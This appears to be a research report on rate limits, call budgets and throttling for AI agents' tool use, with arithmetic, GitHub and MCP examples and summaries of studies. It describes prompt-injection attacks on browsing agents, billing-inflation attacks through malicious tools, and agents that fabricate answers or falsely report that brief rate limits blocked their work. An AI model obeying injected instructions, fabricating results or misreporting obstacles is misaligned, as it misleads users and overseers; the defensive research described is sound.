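# Rate limits and friction on AI agents' tool use, and their cost to legitimate tasks

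## What limits are placed on an AI agent's tool calls, and why?

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools. It plans, acts, reads the result and plans again, whereas a chatbot stops after answering. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (Lazer, Aryal and colleagues, 2026) treats this loop as the core of an agent's design. A tool call is one request in the loop for outside software to read, write, run or send something, for example to fetch a web page, run a shell command or query a database. The model only produces text. The software around it, known as the harness, turns that text into a real call, applies the permissions and returns the result.

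Developers, operators and websites slow, cap, challenge or refuse an AI agent's tool calls to keep servers running, keep bills down or stop the agent doing damage. Friction means any delay, cost, check or refusal between an agent and an action. It affects harmless tasks as well as harmful ones, and how much it hinders them depends a good deal on the kind of friction and where it occurs on the call's path.

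### One task, followed from end to end

Programmers use GitHub to store code and track bugs and requests as "issues". GitHub Next, the company's experimental team, uses an agent to sort new issues. *Meet the Workflows* (2026) gives the agent's full configuration. The agent starts when someone opens or reopens an issue. Its instructions are to list the open issues that have no label, label each one from a list of seven ("bug", "question" and so on) and post a comment explaining the choice.

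The first limit is on requests to the model. If the maintainer runs the agent on one of Anthropic's Claude models, every turn of the loop sends a new request to Anthropic's servers, which count requests and text per minute and dollars per month. Anthropic's *Rate limits* lists a limit of between 4,000 and 13,000 requests a minute for Claude Opus 5.5, depending on the organisation's tier, and a maximum spend of $500 a month on the Start tier.

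The harness sets the next group of limits. It gives this agent five minutes per run, two sets of tools (for issues and for labels) and permission to read issues but not to change them. To add a label, the agent files a request, and a separate job with write permission checks the request and carries it out. GitHub's *Safe Outputs* lists that job's default caps as three labels and one comment per run, on the issue that triggered the run. The agent is instructed to work through every unlabelled issue, but these defaults let it finish only one per run. A maintainer who installs it to clear a backlog of forty issues will find most of them still unlabelled, even though none of the missing labels was rejected as harmful.

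From the harness, the call can travel to GitHub over the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools that other people run. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 177,436 agent tools in public MCP repositories, all created between November 2024 and February 2026. GitHub runs its own MCP server, which it updated in July for the newest version of the standard (GitHub, 2026). The harness contains an MCP client, which requests the server's list of tools. The model picks one, and the client sends a call with the tool's name and arguments. Under the specification (Model Context Protocol, *Tools*, 2026), servers must rate limit these calls and control access to them, and clients should ask the user to confirm sensitive operations. A server may also show each caller only the tools that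 the caller's credentials permit.

Limits can also be enforced between client and server. Since July 2026, each MCP request has been self-contained, with the method and tool name in its headers (Model Context Protocol, 2026). A gateway (a program through which all the traffic passes) can therefore cap calls to a particular tool without reading the message body, as the Agentic AI Foundation points out to gateway operators. Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway* (2025), a draft specification, combines interception, rate limiting and authorisation in the gateway. The July revision also removed sessions from the protocol, so servers can no longer use them to limit calls and have to count by user, credential or network address instead.

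GitHub limits requests to its API, the interface through which programs use the site. According to GitHub's *Rate limits for the REST API*, an authenticated user can make 5,000 requests an hour, and a workflow that uses GitHub's built-in credential can make 1,000 an hour per repository. No more than 100 requests may run at once. Requests that create content have a separate limit, generally 80 a minute and 500 an hour. All apps acting for the same user share that user's 5,000 requests, so a busy agent can use them up and block its owner's other scripts until the limit resets.

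### Six kinds of limit

Sorting the limits along this path by their effect on a call is more useful than sorting them by location.

| What it does | Usual form | Example | Who usually sets it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | Rate limit: a cap on calls served per period | 80 content-creating requests a minute | Model provider, tool owner |
| Exhaust | Call budget: a cap on total calls or money | One comment per run; $500 a month | Operator, model provider |
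| Challenge | A puzzle, or a CAPTCHA (a test meant to be easy for people and hard for programs) | A website tests a browsing agent before it serves a page | Tool owner |
| Ask | Approval prompt | A maintainer approves before the agent starts another workflow | Operator |
| Narrow | Fewer tools or permissions | Read-only access, seven permitted labels | Operator, tool owner |
| Refuse | Block | A rule against deleting databases | Operator, tool owner |

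The operator is whoever configures and deploys the agent, here the maintainer. Surapani and colleagues place the operator second in an order of authority that runs from the human user through the operator, the main agent and its sub-agents to the tool. The model provider is not in that order because it has no authority over the repository, but it can end the task by declining to run the model. The tool owner sees the calls but not the instruction that led to them. Only the operator is well placed to see both, which is probably why most of the narrowing in the triage example happens in the operator's configuration, since it depends on knowing the task.

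A rate limit and a used-up budget can both look like a refused call, but waiting restores the allowance under a rate limit, while a used-up budget stays that way for the rest of the task or billing month. GitHub's *Rate Limiting Controls* describes both kinds of limit for agents that start other agents. There is a fixed ten-second pause between assignments, which nobody can switch off. The pause alone would only slow the growth in the number of agents. If each agent may start three more, the fifth generation has 243 of them, however slowly they arrive. GitHub therefore also caps assignments at one per run by default, so that each agent starts at most one other. The resulting chain can still continue for a long time, so timeouts are needed as well.

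A limit on tool calls also needs a program to count the calls. Microsoft's *Rate Limiting*, a tutorial for developers, sets a maximum of three tool calls in a policy file but warns that the policy software does not enforce it. The developer's own program has to read the maximum and keep count, or the limit has no effect.

### How a rate limit counts

"Sixty calls a minute" sounds like one rule. It is at least three, depending on the algorithm.

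The simplest rate limit is the fixed window. If the limit is sixty calls a minute, the service counts calls from the start of each minute, refuses any after the sixtieth, and resets the count to zero when the next minute begins. GitHub's hourly allowance works this way, and each reply includes the time of the next reset. The weakness of a fixed window is that a program can stay within the limit and still send 120 calls in two seconds, with sixty in the last second of one minute and sixty in the first second of the next.

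A sliding window closes that gap. At each new call, the service counts the calls made in the preceding sixty seconds, so no sixty-second period ever contains more than sixty. This requires the service to record when each recent call arrived. GitHub appears to use this method to cap how often one user may trigger an agent workflow, for example at five runs in sixty minutes. Before each new run, a job checks the user's recent runs and cancels the new one if there are too many. People with write access to the repository are exempt by default. Both sliding and fixed windows still let a client use its whole allowance in the first second and then sit idle for the rest.

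The token bucket deals with bursts directly. (Its tokens are counters, and have nothing to do with the pieces of text that language models process.) The bucket holds at most *b* tokens and gains *r* tokens a second. Each call removes one, and a call that finds the bucket empty fails. If *n* tokens remain now and no calls arrive for *t* seconds, the bucket then holds

$$\min(b,\; n + rt)$$

tokens. Microsoft works through a bucket of three tokens refilled at one a second. Five requests arrive together at time zero. The first three empty the bucket and pass; the fourth and fifth fail, with notice that a token will be available in one second. After one second the bucket holds one token and after two seconds it holds two, if nobody has used the first. Over any stretch of *T* seconds such a bucket serves at most *b* + *rT* calls, which is 63 in a minute, and never more than three at the same instant.

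Agents tend to make calls in bursts. The triage agent may read a dozen issues at once and then send nothing while the model works out a reply. Either kind of window, set at sixty a minute, would let all twelve reads through immediately. The bucket lets three through and makes the last wait nine seconds, even though the agent's average rate is very low. Anthropic uses token buckets and warns customers that the service might enforce a limit of sixty requests a minute as one a second, so a short burst can fail well below the advertised figure. It also sets a "ramp limit" on how fast an organisation's usage may grow from its recent peak, which can restrict a large job that starts all at once.

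### What a refused call gets back

When an agent sends requests too quickly, a web service can reply with HTTP status code 429, which means "too many requests". The reply may include a Retry-After header, which usually gives the number of seconds to wait. A well-built harness waits that long and tries again, so the agent loses only time.

GitHub may respond to a call over the limit with either 429 or 403. Because 403 also means "forbidden", a harness that checks only the code can't tell whether to retry later or treat the call as prohibited. If the response doesn't say how long to wait, GitHub asks clients to wait at least a minute, increase the wait exponentially after each further failure, and eventually give up. GitHub may ban a client that keeps sending requests while rate-limited. It doesn't disclose some of its limits, and clients can't check how close they are to the secondary ones,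 so even a careful operator will find it hard to plan around them.

Anthropic's API returns a 429 with the same error type whether an organisation has exceeded a rate limit or reached its spending cap. The spending-cap reply has no Retry-After header, because access resumes only on the first of the next month unless the organisation obtains a higher limit. Automatic retries fail until access resumes. The reply also contains a more specific error code, which a harness can use to tell the two cases apart if its developer has written it to check.

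With an agent, the refusal may also reach the model. Under the Model Context Protocol specification, the client should pass a failure in the service behind a tool back to the model, so that the model can correct itself and retry. The agent then plans partly from the text of the error message, and can respond quite differently to "wait 30 seconds" than to "access denied".

### Three purposes that pull apart

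The companies that set these limits tend to give several reasons at once. Anthropic cites misuse, capacity, unintended overspending and fair distribution among customers. GitHub cites consistent access for all users and protection against abuse and denial-of-service attacks, in which someone floods a service until nobody can use it. These reasons reflect three separate purposes: sharing capacity, containing cost and preventing harm. Sharing capacity concerns everyone's combined load at a given moment, while containing cost concerns one customer's total, however slowly it builds up. Preventing harm concerns what the calls do, since even a single call may cause harm.

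A limit designed for one of these purposes usually serves the others poorly. One call a second is a sensible limit for protecting a small database, but an agent stuck in a loop can stay within it all day and make 86,400 calls, which would cost $864 at a cent each. A cap of 10,000 total calls limits the bill but doesn't protect the server if all 10,000 arrive in the first minute. Neither limit restricts what the calls do. Microsoft's sample policy pairs its cap of three calls with a separate rule against deleting a database, because the cap alone would allow an agent to delete one on its first call.

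GitHub weights calls by type. Under one of its limits, most writes count as five points and most reads as one, with a maximum of 900 points a minute. But the number of points generally depends on the technical form of the request, so adding a label and deleting something can both count as five. The points are a rough measure of load and would be a bad measure of how much damage a call could do.

Tightening a capacity limit could reduce the harm a hijacked agent can do, but it would also block legitimate work. At 500 content-creating requests an hour, a hijacked agent can post several hundred spam comments. At ten an hour it could do little harm, but a maintainer couldn't answer a hundred old issues in an afternoon. Safety restrictions are likewise a poor substitute for capacity limits. Read-only permission keeps the triage agent from vandalising the repository, but a faulty agent that can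 only read may still use up the repository's thousand requests an hour.

### Two ways for a control to be wrong

A benign task is one that harms nobody and that its user is entitled to have done. Any control that blocks actions will sometimes block a step in a benign task and sometimes let a harmful action through.

| | The action is harmless | The action is harmful or unauthorised |
|---|---|---|
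| **The control blocks it** | False positive | Correct block |
| **The control lets it run** | Correct pass | False negative |

The false positive rate is the share of harmless actions that the control blocks. The false negative rate is the share of harmful or unauthorised actions that it lets through. The two rates are calculated from separate sets of actions, so neither can be worked out from the other. Suppose an agent attempts 1,000 actions, ten of them harmful, and a control blocks eight of the harmful ones and 33 of the harmless ones. Its false negative rate is 2 in 10, or 20%. Although its false positive rate is only about 3.3% (33 in 990), 33 of the 41 actions it blocked were harmless.

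These rates work well for guardrails, the rule sets and classifiers that allow, change or block an action before it runs. They work less well for delays, because a call that succeeds after nine seconds counts as a correct pass, and the delay shows up only in the time the whole task takes. A plain rate limiter counts calls regardless of their content, so it treats harmful and harmless calls the same way if they arrive at the same pace. It can tell them apart only where harmful use is faster or higher in volume than honest use.

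## Which harms does a rate limit stop?

A rate limit helps to the extent that a harm grows with the number or speed of calls. Suppose each call in a harmful run does damage *h*, and someone notices and stops the run after *T* seconds. Behind a token bucket of size *b* that refills at *r* a second, the total damage is at most

$$h\,(b + rT).$$

In a long run, halving the rate limit *r* nearly halves the damage. If the first call does all the damage, changing *r* makes no difference. If nobody is watching, the time *T* before someone stops the agent is unbounded, so the limit only affects how fast the damage accumulates.

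A rate limit works best against flooding a service, because the harm comes from the speed of the requests. A server that can answer 100 requests a second works normally at 90 and fails at 1,000, so keeping traffic below 100 prevents the harm entirely. But the limit has to cover the total traffic from all clients. If each client is limited to 60 requests a minute, a thousand clients can stay within that limit and still send 1,000 requests a second between them, ten times what the server can handle.

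When a program scrapes a whole site, the number of pages it copies matters more than its speed. If the site limits each network address to one page a second, copying a million pages takes eleven and a half days from one address but under three hours from a hundred. Because a limit only delays copying, it protects content that goes stale quickly, such as air fares, better than it protects an archive. Some sites also require visitors to solve a puzzle.

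The harm from an agent stuck in a loop also depends on the total number of calls it makes, and it is mostly financial. A rate limit slows the loss but doesn't stop it.

A rate limit doesn't stop an irreversible deletion, which takes only one call. A spending cap may not stop it either, since a destructive action can cost very little. A blog post, tianpan.co's *The Budget Cap That Fires After the Action Already Shipped* (2026), proposes a separate cap on the number of irreversible actions. Such a cap might refuse an external e-mail when the user has spent 80% of the token budget, yet allow a harmless search at 99%. The right cap for deleting a production database is usually zero, which amounts to a prohibition.

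### The virus throttle

Rate limiting had an early success against computer worms, programs that copy themselves from machine to machine over a network. An infected machine tries to connect to as many different machines as possible, as fast as possible, while a healthy machine connects more slowly and often returns to machines it has contacted recently. In *Throttling Viruses* (2002), Williamson therefore limited only the connections to new machines.

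*Implementing and testing a virus throttle* (Twycross and Williamson, 2003) describes a program the two built at Hewlett-Packard to limit how quickly a machine can connect to new addresses. The program keeps a list of up to five recent addresses and immediately allows any number of connections to them. A connection to any other address goes through if the list has room and otherwise joins a queue. Once a second, the program releases the connection at the head of the queue, along with any others to the same address, and replaces the oldest address on the list with that one. If the queue reaches 100 connections, the program blocks all further connections from the machine.

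A fast worm fills the queue within seconds. If it tries to connect to 20 new machines a second and one connection a second gets through, the queue grows by 19 a second and should reach 100 in a little over five seconds. Twycross and Williamson measured 5.44 seconds, during which five connections got through. Nimda, a real worm, was stopped after a quarter of a second and one connection.

They then released Nimda on an isolated network of 16 machines. Without throttles, it infected all of them in about 20 minutes. With throttles on three-quarters of the machines, it reached only about half the network in that time and hadn't infected all 16 after 70 minutes. Throttling half the machines or fewer did little to slow the worm, although it did reduce the traffic.

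Normal users seem to have hardly noticed the throttle. Researchers who ran it on their own machines reported no slowdown. When Twycross and Williamson replayed recorded traffic from the company's network through a simulator, most of it passed without delay and none of it triggered the block. They described these results as preliminary. Mistakenly throttling legitimate traffic also did little harm, because the throttle delayed connections instead of dropping them, and an affected user would typically wait about a second for a new site.

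The throttle worked because it delayed the behaviour that made the worm dangerous, which was contacting new machines rapidly. A worm could avoid the queue by contacting only one new machine a second, but it would then spread much more slowly.

### Does agent traffic look like that?

A limit on new destinations would affect some legitimate agents much more than others. The agent that sorts GitHub issues would hardly notice it, because it calls only GitHub and its model provider. An agent comparing prices at forty shops looks much more like a worm. If it contacted them all at once, five connections would go through immediately and the last would wait 35 seconds. An agent that opened 120 different sites at once would fill the queue and lose access altogether, although it had done nothing wrong.

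This throttle was also not designed to catch agents stuck in loops. A looping agent may send the same call to the same server thousands of times, and the throttle doesn't delay repeated connections. Applied unchanged, it would miss many loops and slow some legitimate research. Williamson tested the original idea on web browsing data from before AI agents, so an operator would need similar records of agent traffic before trusting the same numbers.

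The idea may transfer better to particular tools. Williamson later designed a version for e-mail, where a virus sends messages much faster than a person does, and to different addresses. An agent hijacked by a spammer would probably do the same. A cap on new recipients per hour would hamper it much more than an agent that answers its owner's regular correspondents. The cap wouldn't stop a hijacker from making the agent send one confidential file to one address.

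### How many actions does an attack need?

Shapira, Gandhi and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Web*, attacked agents that operate a web browser. They planted instructions in comments and images on a harmless-looking travel site and then gave the agents ordinary jobs, such as summarising the page. They sort the possible attacks into nine types and list rate limiting as relevant to seven:

- switching on the camera or microphone
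- extracting personal information
- stealing login credentials
- taking files from the user's computer
- trapping the agent in an endless loop
- acting in the user's name without permission
- redirecting the agent to a site of the attacker's choosing

The remaining two are persuading the agent to abandon its task and making it report false content. Neither needs extra actions, so a rate limit would not stop them.

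They use "rate limiting" to mean a cap on the agent's time or actions, per period or per task, which includes what this report calls a call budget. They consider it particularly effective against endless loops. In one demonstration, an agent followed an instruction, written inside an image, to keep refreshing the page until more content appeared. It refreshed for several minutes and crashed. A cap of a few dozen refreshes would have ended the loop early.

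The case for rate limits is weaker for the other six types. In the same demonstrations, one agent posted a false confession of theft on Twitter, and another opened a system file and sent its contents to the attackers' server. Such attacks take only a few actions. Shapira and colleagues concede that rate limiting "may not prevent a single high-impact action" and claim only that it makes sustained abuse harder and helps expose odd behaviour.

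They also propose a quota that depends on the task. The agent would estimate the task's complexity from the user's original instruction and receive a matching number of actions. An agent asked to summarise one page would get a small quota, which it might exceed by posting comments or visiting unrelated sites. If the agent makes the estimate before it reads any web page, an attacker who controls only the page can't inflate it. But the quota still limits only the number of actions, so if a summary usually takes four and the quota allows eight to be safe, there is room for the Twitter post.

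Shapira and colleagues warn that strict enforcement can interfere with legitimate work, particularly exploratory or multi-step tasks. Better tuning may not solve this, because someone who asks an agent to find out why a program crashes doesn't know whether it will need to read three pages or three hundred, and the agent has little more information.

### Attacks that run up the bill

Some attackers let the agent finish its task but make it use far more tokens than necessary. In *Beyond Max Tokens*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) altered the text that MCP tool servers present to an agent, so that the server draws the agent into a series of long, pointless exchanges before returning the real result. In the most extreme case, Mistral Large wrote 57,255 tokens per query instead of 87, a 658-fold increase. The smallest increase across six models and two sets of tasks was about 66-fold.

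Most tasks still succeeded under attack. Llama 3.3 70B completed 96.2% of one set, compared with 98.1% normally. Zhou and colleagues ran their tests in a simulator with dummy tool results, and the factor of 658 is for output tokens, so an actual bill could grow by a different factor.

A limit on the number of calls would barely affect this attack, because it needs so few. When Zhou and colleagues adapted a rival attack for comparison, they gave it six tool calls to match their own attack's budget. A limit of sixty calls a minute or ten calls a task would not block six calls. They also tested tighter caps on tokens and tool calls per session. These limited the worst-case cost, but for most models the attack still worked and used as much of the allowance as it could. A cap therefore limits the cost of one successful attack, but the attacker may be able to impose that cost again with the next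 query.

*OverServe* (Yu, Mamo and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result with a tool that returns nothing false. The victim is a company that sells software for a flat subscription fee and pays for the agent's model use. The attacker is a customer who supplies a tool for checking whether a background job has finished and asks the agent to confirm completion before it stops. While new updates keep arriving, the tool correctly returns "pending", and the agent checks again.

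One of Yu and colleagues' test tasks, creating a channel and posting a message, normally takes Qwen3.8-27B about five calls. Under attack, it made 40 calls when capped at 40 turns and 200 when capped at 200, so the operator's cap determined the size of the loss. Claude Sonnet 5, however, stopped after 26 calls on this task, without reaching its cap. Every attacked run passed the original task's checks, so an operator who looked only at results would find nothing wrong. The researchers chose the tasks and simulated the background updates, and their figures don't show how often such attacks would succeed against real companies.

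Making the agent wait between checks would save money if the job eventually finished, because the agent would check fewer times before then. Only a cap on the total number of checks would help if the job never finished.

Long sessions are expensive for a further reason, which Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Billable State*, examine. An agent needs its earlier tool results in order to continue, so each new request to the model usually includes them, and the provider bills for them again. If the opening prompt has *P* tokens and every tool result adds *T*, then *N* model calls process

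$$NP + \frac{N(N-1)}{2}\,T$$

input tokens. With *P* at 500 and *T* at 1,000, ten calls process 50,000 tokens and twenty process 200,000. A malicious tool that returns padded results and keeps the session going thus adds more to the bill with every turn. The same arithmetic makes a cap on calls more useful than it looks, because halving the cap cuts the worst case to about a quarter.

Zhang and colleagues could calculate a price for nine benign runs and 69 attack runs. The most expensive benign run cost 2.5 cents, and the most expensive attack cost $3.40. A 10-cent cap would have cut short 51 of the attacks and none of the benign runs. (Their separate figure of 14,293-fold amplification compares a session's total input with its own first call, so it isn't comparable with Zhou's 658.) But a fixed cap can also stop longer legitimate tasks. In a test of 24 workflows on one model, 13 succeeded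 under a fixed 10-cent cap, and 22 succeeded when the harness extended the budget after verifying progress.

Few developers seem to have built in such protection. Zhang and colleagues scanned 3,830 public repositories of MCP servers and related code for four kinds of safeguard and found at least one visible in 71 of them.

### Why a slow loop gets through

Agents can overspend without an attacker. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) catalogues 63 confirmed incidents in which agents overran their budgets, drawn from public reports in 21 software projects between 2023 and 2026. The largest reported loss was about $2,150, by a single user. Because Khan searched specifically for such reports, the catalogue shows that the problem recurs across independent projects but not how common it is.

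Khan's full list has 110 entries, including feature requests and gaps that the software's maintainers acknowledged. Retry loops are the largest group, with 27 entries. The agent fails, tries again and fails again, at perhaps a few cents a time. (Two raters agreed only moderately on how to group the entries, so the ranking is tentative.)

A loop that makes one failed attempt every 30 seconds, at five cents each, stays far below a limit of sixty calls a minute. It costs $144 a day and would pass $2,150 in about fifteen days. A $10 budget stops it after 200 attempts, or 100 minutes. To hold the loop to $10 a day with a rate limit alone, the operator would have to allow only about one call every seven minutes, which would make the agent useless for most work.

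Unlike a rate limit's allowance, a budget doesn't refill over time, so a slow loop takes longer than a fast one to reach the budget but still can't exceed it.

That holds only if the budget counts every call before the money is spent. The program must estimate each call's cost in advance, and Khan's default method sets aside four to six times the eventual cost, so near the end of a budget it may refuse a call that the remaining money would have covered. For some reasoning models, providers also bill for hidden text that the usual output limit doesn't restrict. Khan recommends relying mainly on the provider's own controls for these models.

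A spending cap can also fail when several sub-agents share it. In Khan's tests, a four-line counter kept a single agent within its cap in all 30 runs. When several sub-agents drew on one budget through a counter without a lock, they overspent in all 30 runs, because each could check the balance before the others had recorded their spending. If five sub-agents all read a balance of $1 and spend 80 cents each, the task ends up $3 over. Adding a lock, which makes sub-agents check and reserve money one at a time, eliminated the overspending.

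The budget also has to cover the whole task across services. Microsoft points out that most gateways count usage by API key, the credential attached to each request, but a single agent run may use several keys, providers and sub-agents. It recommends giving each run an identifier and including it in every call, so that all the calls count against one budget.

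## What does throttling do to a legitimate task?

Throttling means slowing or refusing calls to enforce a rate limit. It delays some legitimate tasks by a few seconds and ends others. The outcome depends partly on how many calls the task needs compared with how many the limit allows, and partly on what the agent does when a service refuses a call.

### Why agents run into limits meant for people

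A developer investigating a bug might open thirty issues over an afternoon. An agent tends to send its calls in bursts and can request all thirty within a second or two, so a per-second limit may reject some of the agent's requests even though it would allow all of the developer's.

One instruction can also turn into requests to several services. An agent asked why a website is failing may query the error tracker, the build system and the code host, each with its own limit, and the tightest limit sets the pace for the whole job. A single tool call may itself need several web requests. Scalekit, a software vendor, estimates that a limit of five requests a second amounts to about one tool call a second, once the client's opening handshake and its request for the list of tools count too. (The protocol's July 2026 revision should reduce that overhead.)

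Agents that use the same account can share one limit, so a person who starts four agents may still have only one person's allowance. The monitoring service Honeycomb allows each user 50 calls a minute for most of its MCP tools, and ten for one. According to Senso's *What is the rate limit?*, Senso's server allows 60 requests a minute per API key, counted across all the programs that use the key. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, limits each account to 27 simultaneous connections to its MCP server in any one region and doesn't raise that number on request, so a team running thirty agents on one account in the same region would have to leave three waiting.

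Sentry, which tracks software errors, limits each user of its MCP server to 60 requests per 60 seconds, according to *Never Ship an MCP Server Without a Rate Limit* (nate, 2026), a post on the blog of Zuplo, a company that sells rate limiting. In issue 844 of the server's repository, a user complained that three or four parallel automation runs "saturate the limit within seconds". This is plausible, since four runs making five calls a second each would reach 60 in three seconds. Sentry's ordinary web API instead keeps a separate count for each combination of caller and endpoint (the address of one function). Under that rule, agents doing different jobs for the same user would compete less, but four copies of the same job would still compete.

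GitHub's hourly allowance is larger, but agents exhaust it too. In one conversation, nate asked Claude to look through a busy repository over GitHub's MCP server, and about two minutes later GitHub began refusing calls. The post attributes this to the limit of 5,000 requests an hour. The agent can hardly have made 5,000 requests in two minutes, because that would be 42 a second, and GitHub's separate limit of 900 points a minute should have stopped it first. Either the agent hit that smaller limit or other programs had already used much of the hour's allowance. The post also cites issue 933 of GitHub's MCP repository, in which one user's count rose from 2,995 to 4,192 within seconds while an editor extension was using the server.

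Sometimes the client software exceeds the rate limit before the agent starts work. Amazon's documentation server once allowed roughly one request every fifteen seconds from each network address. A client would connect, immediately request the list of tools, receive a 429 error and mark the server as unavailable. According to nate, Amazon fixed this in April 2026. *Sanity MCP Server Error* (2026), a similar complaint on the forum of the code editor Cursor, reports that Cursor sent repeated parallel requests for the same tool list, ignored the server's instruction to wait, and lost the tools until someone restarted the editor.

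### How much longer the task takes

Suppose a token bucket starts full with *b* tokens and refills at *r* a second. The first *b* calls can run at once. After that a new token arrives every 1/*r* seconds, so call number *k* can't run before (*k* − *b*)/*r*. If an agent would make its *N* calls at a steady *a* a second without a limit, the task ends at about

$$\max\left(\frac{N}{a},\; \frac{N-b}{r}\right)$$

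seconds. For a long task whose calls arrive faster than *r*, the second term is the larger, and the agent's own speed no longer matters.

An agent that makes five calls a second would finish a 200-call task in 40 seconds without a limit. If each call uses one token from a bucket that starts with 20 and refills at one a second, the task takes (200 − 20)/1 = 180 seconds. The limit doesn't slow a task of 25 calls or fewer, because the bucket loses a net four tokens a second and so lasts five seconds. It also doesn't slow an agent that makes one call at a time and spends three seconds on each model reply.

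If four such agents share the bucket, they need 800 calls between them, and the last call runs at (800 − 20)/1 = 780 seconds, or thirteen minutes. The last call runs at the same time whether the agents run in parallel or one after another, but running them in parallel can make most of them finish later. All four finish near 780 seconds if the bucket serves them in rotation, compared with 180, 380, 580 and 780 seconds if it completes each agent's calls before starting the next agent's.

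Delays from throttling matter when a task has a deadline. *ClawEnvKit* (2026), a system for generating agent tests, stops any task still running after 300 seconds and scores it zero. A single agent would finish within that time. Four agents taking turns under the same limit would all run out of time, and if they were served one after another, only the first would finish.

Some services add a penalty that the formula leaves out. According to dbt Labs' *API rate limits*, a customer of the company's data software who exceeds the limit receives a 429 error and then a five-minute cooldown. One call over the limit therefore delays an agent for as long as *ClawEnvKit* allows for the entire task.

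A hard cap on calls ends every task that needs more calls than the cap allows, but doesn't delay the others. Suppose 90 of an operator's 100 tasks need 40 calls each and the other ten need 200. A cap of 100 calls per task lets the 90 finish but stops each of the other ten after 100 calls. Those ten tasks waste 1,000 calls, over a fifth of the 4,600 that the agents make. The rate limit in the example above would have let every task finish, and each of the ten long ones would have taken three minutes if it ran alone.

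An operator choosing a cap therefore needs to know how many calls successful tasks take, including the unusual ones. *ToolMisuseBench* (2026) offers a way to measure this. It computes an agent's success at each cap on tool calls and summarises the results as the area under the resulting curve, so that an agent can't look reliable merely because it had unlimited retries. The same curve, drawn from an operator's own tasks, would show how many of them each cap would cause to fail.

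### What an agent does after a refusal

The arithmetic assumes that a refused call eventually runs. That's a fair assumption for an ordinary program with retry code, but an agent often has to choose its next step from the text of the error message.

Rate limit error messages can be hard for agents to use. In April 2026 danmoseley, a contributor to GitHub's MCP server, proposed a change titled *errors: improve rate limit error messages for AI agents*. The server was passing on the raw error, which put a web address, a 403 code and a user number before a bracketed note that the limit resets in "2m59s". Agents that received it might retry immediately, wait too briefly and fail again, or wait far longer than necessary. The proposed message gives the operation, the reason and the time to wait. The proposal drew on a collection of errors that real agents had met, but danmoseley gives no figures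 for how often each mistake occurred.

Even when the rate-limit message is clear, a model can wait only if the harness pauses for it or it has a tool that does. If it retries immediately, each attempt requires another model call, which usually resends the whole conversation. With 50,000 tokens of history, three failed retries send 150,000 tokens to the model provider without advancing the task.

Few experiments isolate the effect of a rate limit on task completion. The clearest evidence comes from *AgentFaultBench* (Gupta, 2026), which tested agents on a private installation of GitLab, a service for storing code and tracking issues. Each agent had to read files, check the existing issues, create a new issue, write a report and verify the result. The prompt supplied the wording of the issue and the report, so the test was whether the agent could carry out the steps. In some runs, the software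 rejected the request to create the issue and imposed a one-second wait. In others, it rejected a write of any eligible kind and imposed a five-second wait.

The table shows how many runs out of 24 ended with the correct issue and report in place. In the columns without a retry, the software waited for the limit to expire but relied on the agent to repeat the call.

| Model | No limit | One-second limit | Five-second limit | One second, one automatic retry | Five seconds, one automatic retry |
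|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 24 | 14 | 11 | 24 | 24 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 24 | 21 | 20 | 23 of 23 known | 24 |
| GPT-4.1 | 24 | 23 | 21 | 24 | 24 |

Together, the three models completed all 72 runs without a limit and 110 of 144 with one, so nearly a quarter of the limited runs failed. With one automatic retry, every run whose outcome is known succeeded. The delay was only a few seconds, and the failures came from how the agents handled the refusal.

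A second experiment by Gupta shows how easily an agent can give up. When an agent tried to finish with steps still undone, the software gave it another turn, with either a neutral reminder or advice that listed the unfinished steps. The advice ended by telling the agent to report the task as incomplete if a required step remained blocked. With GPT-4o mini, the agent given the reminder succeeded and the agent given the advice failed in 20 matched pairs, all involving rate limits. In those pairs, the advised agents called none of their six available tools and reported that rate limiting had prevented the work, although the limit had lasted only one or five seconds. Gupta can't tell whether the final instruction or another part of the advice caused this, and the results for the two GPT-4.1 models were inconclusive.

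These are old models, and the tasks are small variations on one workflow. In later runs, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 completed every recoverable case whose outcome is known, but those runs all included automatic recovery, so they don't show how the newer models would do without it. A five-second limit also doesn't test what an agent would do when told to wait 59 minutes.

Users can easily notice when an agent honestly gives up. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) studied cases in which the agent instead presents a wrong answer as fact. The study injected nine kinds of fault into 30 tasks and ran four agents (two Llama 3.1 models, DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Haiku 4.5). None of the faults was a rate-limit error (HTTP 429), but one was a timeout with a 50% chance of clearing on each retry, which reasonably approximates a busy service. After a timeout, 60.0%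 of runs ended with the right answer, 25.3% with no answer or an honest report of failure, and 14.7% with a fabricated answer.

Incomplete data was much more dangerous than an error. In one task, a tool returned only half the rows of a sales table, and the agent reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750. When Kaynar and colleagues replaced such partial results with a plain statement that the data was unavailable, at the same point in the same tasks, fabrication fell from 35.2% to 16.0%. A service shedding load would therefore do better to refuse a query than to return fewer rows without warning, even though partial data looks more helpful.

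Retrying doesn't always help an agent. Some of the faults never cleared, like a spending cap that lasts until the end of the month. In 129 runs, the agent repeated a call with such a fault three or more times, and only 10.9% of those runs reached the right answer another way. Most of the rest reported failure after the extra attempts.

Other benchmarks from 2026 include throttling in a mixture of faults. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), 20% of injected faults are 429s and 30% are timeouts. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) distinguishes a temporary 429, which a retry can overcome, from an account suspension, which it can't. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) injects timeouts and six other kinds of fault, and applies the chosen fault rate to each tool step. At a rate of 10%, a ten-step task has a 65% chance of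 at least one fault if the faults are independent. The same would hold for random throttling on a real service, which is a reason to expect long tasks to suffer most. But operators can't tell from an overall score on mixed faults how much of the loss comes from rate limits.

### Can an agent manage a budget if it knows it?

An agent that knew how many calls it had left might save them for the steps where they matter. Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this in *To Call or Not to Call*. They gave language models a web search tool and 500 questions about people, products and other entities. The prompt stated a total budget of $10,000, a price for each search, and the number of questions answered and searches made so far. One version also stated how many searches remained. The money was imaginary. By changing the price, the researchers could allow anything from a handful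 of searches to one for every question.

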